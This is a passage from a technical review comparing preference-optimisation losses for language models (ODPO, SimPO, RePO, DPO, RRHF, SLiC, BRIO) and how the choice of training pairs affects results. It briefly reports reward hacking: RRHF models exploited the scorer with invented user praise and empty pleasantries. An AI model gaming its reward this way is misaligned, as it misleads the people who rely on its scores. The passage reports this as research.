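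Here $s$ is a quality score, such as a classifier's output or a human rating. The logarithm makes the offset negative for differences below 1, so ODPO raises the required lead only for pairs whose scores differ by more than 1. At the start of training, when the implicit rewards are zero, a pair whose scores differ by $d$ gets $d/(1+d)$ of the maximum weight. That is 9% for a difference of 0.1, 50% for a difference of 1 and 67% for a difference of 2, whereas DPO starts every pair at 50%. Much of ODPO's effect may therefore come from giving little weight to pairs that are nearly tied.

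ODPO worked clearly better than DPO at generating film reviews with a positive tone. With 7,500 pairs and $\beta = 0.5$, it reached an average reward of 0.87 at a KL divergence of 3.1 from the starting model. DPO reached 0.83 at a divergence of 4.1, and SLiC-HF with a margin of 1 reached 0.81 at 3.6. The evidence on summaries is much weaker. Amini and colleagues took the offsets from human ratings on a seven-point scale and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries of 100 posts. ODPO's win rate against DPO was between 48% and 62%, depending on the sampling temperature.

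Amini and colleagues contrast ODPO with SLiC, whose margin they describe as independent of the outputs. That is true of SLiC-HF, but the original SLiC paper had already tested a quality-dependent margin and found no advantage. The two results are compatible if the value of such a margin depends on how accurately the score measures quality. In ODPO's film-review experiment, the classifier that set the offsets also measured success, so the differences were exact. SLiC calculated differences from similarity to a reference text, which is a rough guide to quality.

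### SimPO, term by term

SimPO returns to averages per token and a fixed margin, and drops the reference model:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log P(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log P(y^- \mid x) - \delta\right)$$

With no reference model, $\beta$ only sets the scale of the scores. Most of the parts are familiar:

| Loss | Score | Margin | Curve | Likelihood term | Reference model |
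|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | log-probability over $\lvert y\rvert^{\alpha}$ | by rank | hinge | yes | no |
| SLiC-HF | log-probability | fixed | hinge | yes | no |
| RRHF | average per token | none | hinge | yes | no |
| DPO | log-ratio | none | logistic | no | yes |
| ODPO | log-ratio | by quality | logistic | no | yes |
| SimPO | average per token | fixed | logistic | no | no |

SimPO uses the same score as RRHF, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, and its margin works like BRIO's for a single pair. It takes its logistic curve from DPO. For A and B, with A preferred, RRHF's ranking term is zero because A's score is already higher, by 0.3 per token. With SimPO's settings for Mistral-Base ($\beta = 2$, $\delta = 1.6$), SimPO's loss is 1.31, and the pair still has 73% of its maximum weight.

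That margin is large. Dividing it by $\beta$ gives a lead of 0.8 per token, or 40 in total log-probability between two 50-token outputs. The best setting varied a good deal, though, and for Mistral-Instruct it was only 0.12 per token. SLiC used a margin of 10 and SLiC-HF a margin of 1, regardless of length. BRIO's margin of 0.001 amounts to 2.5 between adjacent 50-token candidates with $\alpha = 2$.

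Meng and colleagues removed each part of SimPO in turn, and later added the same parts to DPO. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
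| DPO with a margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

Length normalisation matters most. Without it, SimPO fell below DPO on both Mistral-Base and Mistral-Instruct and produced long, repetitive text. Adding it to DPO helped Mistral-Base but hurt Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Preferred responses tended to be longer in the pairs for Mistral-Base, while preferred and rejected responses were about equally long in the pairs for Mistral-Instruct. But SimPO needed the normalisation even with the balanced pairs, so a loss seems to need either a reference model or a length correction, and having both seems to help only when the data are biased towards length.

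DPO's reference model already shifts the comparison by a different amount for each pair, which may be why adding a fixed margin didn't help. In SimPO, increasing the margin kept improving the ranking of held-out pairs, but the quality of the answers rose and then fell. A larger margin also made the preferred responses less probable, the same displacement that a likelihood term counteracts.

Meng and colleagues justify using the average log-probability per token by saying that it guides generation but DPO's training ignores it. The average does guide beam search with a length correction, but their AlpacaEval answers came from ordinary sampling, which never compares the averages of finished responses. The benefit more likely comes from training, where averaging stops long responses from dominating the updates.

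### SimPO against its predecessors

SimPO had the highest length-corrected win rate on all four models:

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.1 | 26.9 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | 10.8 | 31.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

(For Llama-3-Base, the paper also prints 12.3 for SLiC-HF and 12.1 for RRHF, apparently because some rows changed places. The ranking against DPO and SimPO is the same either way.)

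RRHF and SimPO use the same score, but SimPO was ahead by 7 to 13 points. RRHF's likelihood term may account for most of that gap. In a later experiment on Llama-3-Instruct with better labels, SimPO scored 53.7 and RRHF 37.9. Adding a likelihood term to SimPO lowered its score to 41.4, so only the remaining 3.5 points would be due to the margin and the logistic curve. The same term raised SimPO's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered its scores on ARC and TruthfulQA by about three points each.

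The hyperparameter search also favoured SimPO. Meng and colleagues tuned every method, but they never tried RRHF or SLiC-HF with a likelihood weight below 0.1. For SLiC-HF, they tried margins of 0.1 to 2 in total log-probability, whereas SimPO's margin on Mistral-Base is equivalent to 240 for a 300-token answer. The comparison therefore shows that SimPO beats the older losses roughly as their inventors specified them, but not that it would beat a hinge loss on the same scores.

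SimPO's advantage over DPO is smaller and depends on the measure. With the better labels, SimPO scored 53.7 to DPO's 48.2 after correction for length, but both won 47.5% of comparisons without the correction. There is also some evidence from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models. A version of Google's Gemma 2 trained with SimPO rose from 36th to 25th place there, but no DPO version competed.

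### Back to the hinge

By mid-2025, SimPO had become what *MDPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, calls one of the most popular preference optimisation methods. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, then simplified it by replacing the logistic curve with a hinge:

$$L_{\text{RePO}} = \max\left(0,\; \delta - \frac{\log P(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|} + \frac{\log P(y^- \mid x)}{|y^-|}\right)$$

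Wu and colleagues start from SimPO's $\beta$. If the margin per token stays fixed while $\beta$ grows, a pair's weight drops more sharply from full below the margin to zero above it, and in the limit the loss becomes a hinge. When they raised $\beta$ from 1 to 10, SimPO improved and then levelled off. RePO, which has no $\beta$ to tune, did about as well as SimPO at high $\beta$, with length-corrected win rates of 51.1% for Llama 3 and 66.6% for Gemma 2. Liu, Liu and Cohan had already seen the same tendency when they removed the reference model from DPO and found that a $\beta$ of 100 worked best.

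The margin still mattered. Performance rose and then fell as Wu and colleagues increased it, although a value of 0.5 worked reasonably well for all their models. Because of the hinge, pairs already past the margin had no influence on training, and their share grew from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400.

Wu and colleagues describe RePO as SimPO without $\beta$ and SLiC-HF without its likelihood term. RePO is also BRIO's 2022 ranking term, applied to two candidates with $\alpha = 1$. At least for losses without a reference model, these results support using both length correction and a margin, as BRIO did, over dropping the margin, as RRHF did, or dropping the length correction, as SLiC did.

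It is still unclear why BRIO's ranking term alone destroyed the model's ability to write, while SimPO and RePO work without a likelihood term. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, probably explains part of the difference. BRIO's peaked at 0.00002, at least 20 times as high as the rates Meng and colleagues used for SimPO. Even within SimPO's range, doubling the rate from 0.0000005 to 0.000001 raised Llama 3's AlpacaEval score from 44.6 to 53.7 but cut its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 77.0% to 57.4%. The learning rate had little effect on Gemma 2, and Meng and colleagues could not say why.

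## Which candidates are compared

RePO's 2025 loss was nearly the same as BRIO's 2022 ranking term, but by then the source of the training pairs had often changed. BRIO and SLiC ranked candidates that the model in training had generated. Many projects that used DPO took their pairs from public datasets of other models' outputs. Researchers call candidates on-policy if they come from the model in training or a recent copy of it, and off-policy if they come from elsewhere ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model that acts).

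On-policy candidates, which are sampled from the model being trained, show where it makes mistakes. This is useful because making a bad output less probable only helps if the model might have written it. But these samples are rarely much better than the model's usual output, whereas a stronger model or a person can supply better examples.

### The model's own outputs in BRIO and SLiC

For SLiC, Zhao and colleagues generated candidates from the SFT model in three ways. Training on candidates from beam search raised the average ROUGE score by 3.70%, compared with 3.51% for nucleus sampling and 3.26% for diverse beam search. The choice of method didn't change ROUGE-1 by more than 0.2 points on any dataset. Generating the candidates in the same way as the final outputs helped slightly.

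Beam search came first even though its candidates resemble one another most. Systems that generate a list and let a second model pick from it work better with varied lists, as Zhao and colleagues point out. A likely reason for the difference is that a picker benefits from one excellent entry, while a ranking loss can also learn from small differences between ordinary ones. (Under DPO, pairs of near-identical refusals later did harm.)

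The choice of SFT model mattered more than the search method. Zhao and colleagues compared two checkpoints from fine-tuning. The one with the best ROUGE score gave a 3.96% gain, and the one with the lowest perplexity on the reference texts gave 4.93%. However, each checkpoint was also the starting point for calibration, so the difference may not come from the candidates.

Liu and colleagues used only diverse beam search to generate candidates for BRIO, but they also tried a second round of training. They generated new candidates with the trained model, ranked them by ROUGE, and continued training. ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail rose by only 0.23 points, from 47.78 to 48.01, compared with 3.49 points in the first round. They tested the second-round result for significance only against BART, not against the first-round model. The second round reached its best score very quickly, and they suggested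 generating candidates continually during training, but left this to future work.

BRIO also gets much of its gain from few inputs. With candidates for only 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 to 45.81, over 40% of the gain from using the full training set. Using fewer inputs saves time, because generating candidates for a whole training set can take as long as training on them.

### Gaps and variety among candidates

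Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of candidate choice, *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, in the same month that DPO came out. They used long documents, specifically hospital records, chemistry papers and biomedical papers. Two summarisation models, PRIMERA and LongT5, each generated ten candidates per document. A selection rule picked four of the twenty, the most that fitted in GPU memory. The researchers then trained PRIMERA on these four with BRIO's loss, changing only the selection rule between runs.

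The table gives the gain over the SFT model on a combination of ROUGE and BERTScore, in standard deviations:

| Rule for picking four candidates | Clinical | Chemical | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.220 | 0.081 | 0.028 | 0.110 |
| Highest quality | 0.218 | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.098 |
| Lowest quality | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| Largest gaps in quality | 0.235 | 0.062 | 0.032 | 0.110 |
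| Smallest gaps in quality | 0.158 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.067 |
| Most varied wording | 0.274 | 0.054 | 0.015 | 0.114 |
| Least varied wording | 0.275 | −0.049 | 0.020 | 0.082 |
| Top of the beam | 0.287 | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.128 |
| Bottom of the beam | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.062 |

Sets of good candidates and sets of bad ones worked equally well, but sets with small quality gaps between candidates did worse than sets with large gaps. Across all the selection rules, the size of the gap correlated with the result at 0.48, 0.29 and 0.38 on the three datasets, while average quality correlated with the result at 0.12, −0.10 and −0.51. Adams and colleagues conclude that the gap matters more than absolute quality.

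The evidence is suggestive at best. With only 14 rules, correlations of this size could be due to chance, and selecting candidates at random worked as well as selecting those with the largest gaps. Variety helped only on the chemistry papers. The best results came from the outputs to which the model assigned the highest probability, which fits the case for on-policy candidates, but these outputs were also better summaries on average. Adams and colleagues report trends and do not claim causation.

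They also trained PRIMERA to be more faithful to the source, with a different loss that contrasts reference texts and paraphrases with deliberately falsified versions. Here small gaps scored higher than large ones on a measure of faithfulness (0.149 versus 0.114). The best rule (0.179) picked falsified texts to which the model assigned high probability and true ones to which it assigned low probability. Training on easy pairs, which the model already ordered correctly, gave only 0.083. The best gap therefore depended on the goal and the loss, even within one study.

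### Does RRHF learn the best of n samples?

RRHF accepts candidates from any source, and Yuan and colleagues varied the source more widely than the 2022 papers had. They started from LLaMA, from Alpaca, and from a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on the preferred replies in the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Before RRHF, the three had average rewards of −1.89, −1.18 and −1.46. The candidates were the dataset's two replies, four of the model's own from diverse beam search, or both:

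| Starting model | Candidates | Average reward of the best candidate | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Dataset | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca | Dataset | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Fine-tuned Alpaca | Dataset | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| LLaMA | Own and dataset | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | Own and dataset | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Fine-tuned Alpaca | Own and dataset | −1.11 | −1.19 |
| Alpaca | Own | −1.02 | −1.08 |
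| Alpaca, second round | Own and dataset | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Alpaca, third round | Own and dataset | −0.65 | −0.94 |

When trained only on the dataset's replies, all three models ended at −1.31, despite different starting points. LLaMA improved greatly, but Alpaca got worse because its own replies had been better than the ones it learned from. RRHF's likelihood term probably explains much of this convergence. It trains the model to imitate the better reply in each pair, so three passes over the same replies would make all three models write in much the same way.

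Yuan and colleagues noticed that the last two columns are close, and concluded that RRHF learns "best-of-n" sampling. This method generates n replies to every query, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. It is effective but multiplies the computation needed for each answer by n. If RRHF could train a model to write replies as good as the best of n on its first attempt, the extra computation would be needed only during training.

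The first round supports the claim. Picking the best of four Alpaca replies with the reward model gave −0.97. RRHF reached −1.03 with candidates from diverse beam search and −0.96 with candidates from ordinary random sampling, so it roughly matched best-of-four while writing a single reply. (Sampling therefore did better here than beam search, the opposite of SLiC's result.)

Later rounds fit the claim less well. In the first round, the trained model covered about 80% of the distance between the average candidate and the best one, but in the third it covered only about 27%. Yuan and colleagues blame the invented user praise at the end of some replies, which they cut off when testing the model but not when scoring its training candidates. They report that without the cut, the model's reward again came close to the best candidate's. The claim therefore still holds, but RRHF learns whatever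 the scorer ranks first, and by the third round that included some invented praise. The second round did improve the replies modestly, since annotators preferred them to the first round's in 10 of 100 comparisons and found no difference in the rest.

### Two routes in SLiC-HF

Zhao and colleagues tried two sources of candidates for SLiC-HF. The direct version trained on existing human comparisons, which covered only summaries by other writers and models. The length of the trained model's summaries never stabilized. The other version trained on ranked samples from the model itself and converged reliably. They suspect the direct version did worse because the summaries in the human data were unlike their model's own.

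Training on the model's own samples also gave a higher win rate than the direct route, 86.21% to 82.92%, but the win rates were measured with the same ranking model that had labelled the samples. That ranking model had also been used to select the direct route's checkpoint. When the reward model labelled the samples instead, the win rate was 82.42%, no better than the direct route's. The main advantage of on-policy candidates in this experiment was stable training.

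Sampling 64 candidates per post instead of 8 raised the win rate only from 86.21% to 86.41% and made the summaries about three words longer. The way Zhao and colleagues formed pairs may explain part of why the gain was so small. About half the matches in a knockout tournament are in the first round, whether there are 8 candidates (4 of 7 matches) or 64 (32 of 63), so the typical pair is much the same. Enlarging the generator from 770 million to 11 billion parameters made far more difference. The win rate reached 96.10%, though the larger model also started higher, at 62.34% instead of 44.96%.

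### DPO and ready-made pairs

Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure that begins like SLiC's, by sampling two outputs per prompt from the reference model. People then compare the two. The paper adds that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets, and two of its three experiments did. The summaries came from a different but similarly trained SFT model, and the dialogue replies came from an unidentified large model. Only the film-review experiment used pairs of the model's own outputs, and a sentiment classifier labeled them with no need for human labels.

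This change follows from DPO's removal of the reward model. The earlier methods could label new candidates with a metric or a trained scorer, but DPO needs a judge for every new pair. The change also looked harmless in the derivation, because if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the comparisons determine all the differences in reward, DPO has the same optimum whoever wrote the outputs.

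Reuse became so common that researchers began studying the datasets themselves. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examines existing preference datasets and builds a cleaner one from them, dropping pairs in which the rejected output scores at least as high as the preferred one. Such filtering can make the labels more accurate and widen the average score gap between preferred and rejected outputs, but it cannot supply outputs that resemble those of the model being trained.

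### Back to fresh candidates

Evidence against fixed datasets accumulated slowly. Pairs of the model's own outputs usually worked better than pairs from elsewhere, both in the 2023 study that separated the reference model from the loss curve and in Yan and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

By 2024, several groups were generating new pairs during training. In iterative DPO, the latest model generates a large batch of candidates, a scorer labels them, and another round of DPO follows, as in BRIO's loop. Online DPO does this at every training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the usual version: sample several responses per prompt, score them with a reward model, pair the highest with the lowest, apply DPO's loss, and repeat. This requires a reward model, which DPO had made unnecessary, but not PPO's value model.

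*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) lists nine such methods and analyses the simplest, in which the current model generates every new batch. One reason to use these methods is the mismatch between old pairs and a changing model. The paper adds another, that fixed data can reinforce undesirable behaviours of whichever model produced it.

Repeated rounds have helped some methods much more than others. BRIO gained 0.23 ROUGE points, while Pang and colleagues' model gained 8.5 percentage points on grade-school mathematics in three further rounds. The labels probably account for much of the difference. A correct final answer remains a good sign of quality however much the model changes, whereas similarity to one reference text can improve only so far, and a learned reward model becomes easier to exploit with each round. Such exploitation occurred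 in RRHF's earlier online run, where the responses collapsed into empty pleasantries.

A common compromise is to train for a single round on the model's own outputs. For *OffSeeker* (2026), a model that carries out long research tasks, the SFT model attempted each task several times. The developers paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst and kept the pairs whose scores differed, about 21,000 in all. Apart from the DPO loss, this is close to what SLiC-HF did in 2023.

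*CroCo* (2026), a method for tuning multilingual models on their own outputs, directly tests whether the source of the training pairs matters. When each model trained on pairs of its own outputs, DPO won in 10 of 14 settings for EuroLLM-9B and in 11 of 14 for the smaller aya-3B. When EuroLLM-9B trained on aya-3B's outputs instead, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the data rather than its quality. But changing the generator also changes the quality of the outputs and the gaps between them, so this experiment alone cannot separate the three effects.

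*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which aims to reduce hallucination in models that interpret images, argues mathematically for on-policy data. It claims that if the reference model gives the preferred output almost no probability, the implicit reward becomes infinite and the pair's weight in training falls to zero. This leaves out the probability that the model in training gives the same output, which is the numerator of the ratio in the implicit reward. That model begins as a copy of the reference model, so the two probabilities start equal, the implicit reward starts at zero, and the pair starts with half its maximum weight, like any other.

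However, DPO can nearly stop learning from a pair while the preferred output is still too unlikely for the model ever to write it. Suppose training raises the preferred output's log-probability from −240 to −200. With $\beta = 0.1$, its implicit reward is now 4, and if the rejected output's log-probability hasn't changed, the pair has only 2% of its maximum weight left. Training on such a pair helps only if what the model learns carries over to outputs it does write.

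### Learning from two weak outputs

That kind of transfer can work surprisingly well. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can improve by learning the difference between two outputs, even if neither is better than its own.

Their simplest experiment measured quality by the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the number to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO training that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it at about 6. The model trained to prefer three headings to two had learned to write more headings, and nothing in the loss limited the number to three. The same mechanism could explain why summaries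 grew without limit when SLiC-HF trained directly on human comparisons.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had built its preference data with much larger models and paid roughly \$10,000 for GPT-4o to score the responses. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model but replaced every preferred response with one from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected response with one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They used no judge and assumed that the larger model's response was better, an assumption that matched GPT-4o's judgment in 80.5% of cases.

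| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

GPT-4o rated the original preferred responses 4.44 out of 5 and Qwen 3B's only 3.98, but training on either set gave equally good results. Qwen 3B averaged 57.5, about the same as the 57.2 of the SFT model it helped to train. On the competition problems of MATH, however, Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and the SFT model 31.2, so the SFT model's rise to 42.6 there may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The Llama pairs are clearer evidence that a model can improve without a stronger teacher. On grade-school mathematics, the two Llama models scored 75.7 and 44.4, and training on their responses raised the SFT model's score from 76.0 to 81.5.

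Geng and colleagues tested how much the gap in quality between the two responses matters by building 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the gap in GPT-4o's ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the preferred responses helped until they matched the level of the model in training, but added little after that, whereas ordinary fine-tuning kept improving with the quality of its targets.

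The paper also explains, with a proof for a simple classifier, why this can work. Training moves the student towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one. The difference between the teachers points towards the correct classifier even if both are poor, and with many dimensions, their errors are mostly unrelated to the student's. But the student picks up those errors if training goes on too long, so there is a best time to stop.

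### Quality, gap or source

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, published a month later, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude nearly the opposite, that the quality of the preferred output matters most. Better preferred outputs consistently improved results when the researchers kept the rejected ones fixed, but the quality of the rejected outputs made little difference when the preferred ones were fixed. Results also improved when they raised the quality of both and kept the gap constant.

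Much of this is compatible with the delta learning results. Making the rejected outputs worse widens the gap, and in Geng and colleagues' experiments, too, widening the gap made no difference once it was large enough. The constant-gap result is harder to reconcile. It would fit if the preferred outputs had been worse than those of the model being trained, since their quality still mattered in that case.

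Pan and colleagues also derive a formula for what DPO learns, without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the preferred outputs come from a distribution $P_+$ and the rejected ones independently from $P_-$, the loss is lowest when

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{P_+(y \mid x)}{P_-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the rejected outputs come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the right side is $P_+$, so DPO imitates the preferred outputs. Pan and colleagues take this as support for the view that a model can't become much better than the preferred outputs in its data.

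But their formula also allows delta learning. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the preferred answers are correct 40% of the time and the rejected ones 20%. With $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the probability of correct answers by 2 and of wrong ones by 0.75, so after normalization the trained model is right 80% of the time. Imitating the preferred answers would have lowered its accuracy to 40%. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the ratio. The ratio between the two distributions therefore limits the model, and the preferred outputs set a ceiling only in special cases.

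Pan and colleagues have a stronger argument about missing outputs. They prove that DPO does not raise the probability of an excellent output that appears in no pair. This can't be exactly true of a real network, because training on some outputs changes the probabilities of others. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" began to answer "Yes". But nothing guarantees that these side effects favour good outputs.

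The same paper analyses a mixed design in which the preferred outputs are excellent and fixed, while the model keeps generating new rejected outputs. This is essentially ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred outputs. When training lowers the probability of the model's own samples with equal weight, the updates cancel out on average because the probabilities must add up to 1. On-policy candidates are therefore informative only if a label distinguishes the better ones from the worse.

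Other studies disagree about how large the gap should be. Pan and colleagues cite work finding that larger gaps help (Khaki et al.; Gou and Nguyen) and work finding that moderate gaps are best (Pattnaik et al.; Xiao et al., 2025). They also cite warnings that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable.

The papers disagree most about the source of the pairs. Every pair in the Tülu experiment was off-policy, and the model still gained 6.2 points, while *CroCo* attributes its weak off-policy results to the source. Unlike *CroCo*, Geng and colleagues built a reliable gap into their data by pairing outputs from models of different sizes. Off-policy pairs may work well if the gap is large and reflects a difference worth learning. On-policy pairs may work with a smaller or less useful gap because they compare outputs that the model itself writes. This is a guess, because no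 experiment in these papers varies source, gap and quality independently.

Whether a model can improve from replies worse than its own also depends on the loss, which most of these studies don't consider. Alpaca got worse when trained on such replies with RRHF, which includes a likelihood term. Geng and colleagues saw a gain with DPO and SimPO, which have no such term, and their tests of fine-tuning on weak responses suggest that adding one would have reduced the gain. Developers who restore the likelihood term to improve performance on mathematics may therefore need better preferred outputs than plain DPO requires.

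Training on pairs of high-quality responses can still make a model worse. Of Geng and colleagues' 21 datasets, only two left the 8-billion-parameter model worse than before training. The preferred responses in those two came from the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, and the rejected responses came from the 32-billion and 14-billion models. Both responses in these pairs were probably better than most of what the 8-billion-parameter model would have written, and DPO made both less likely.
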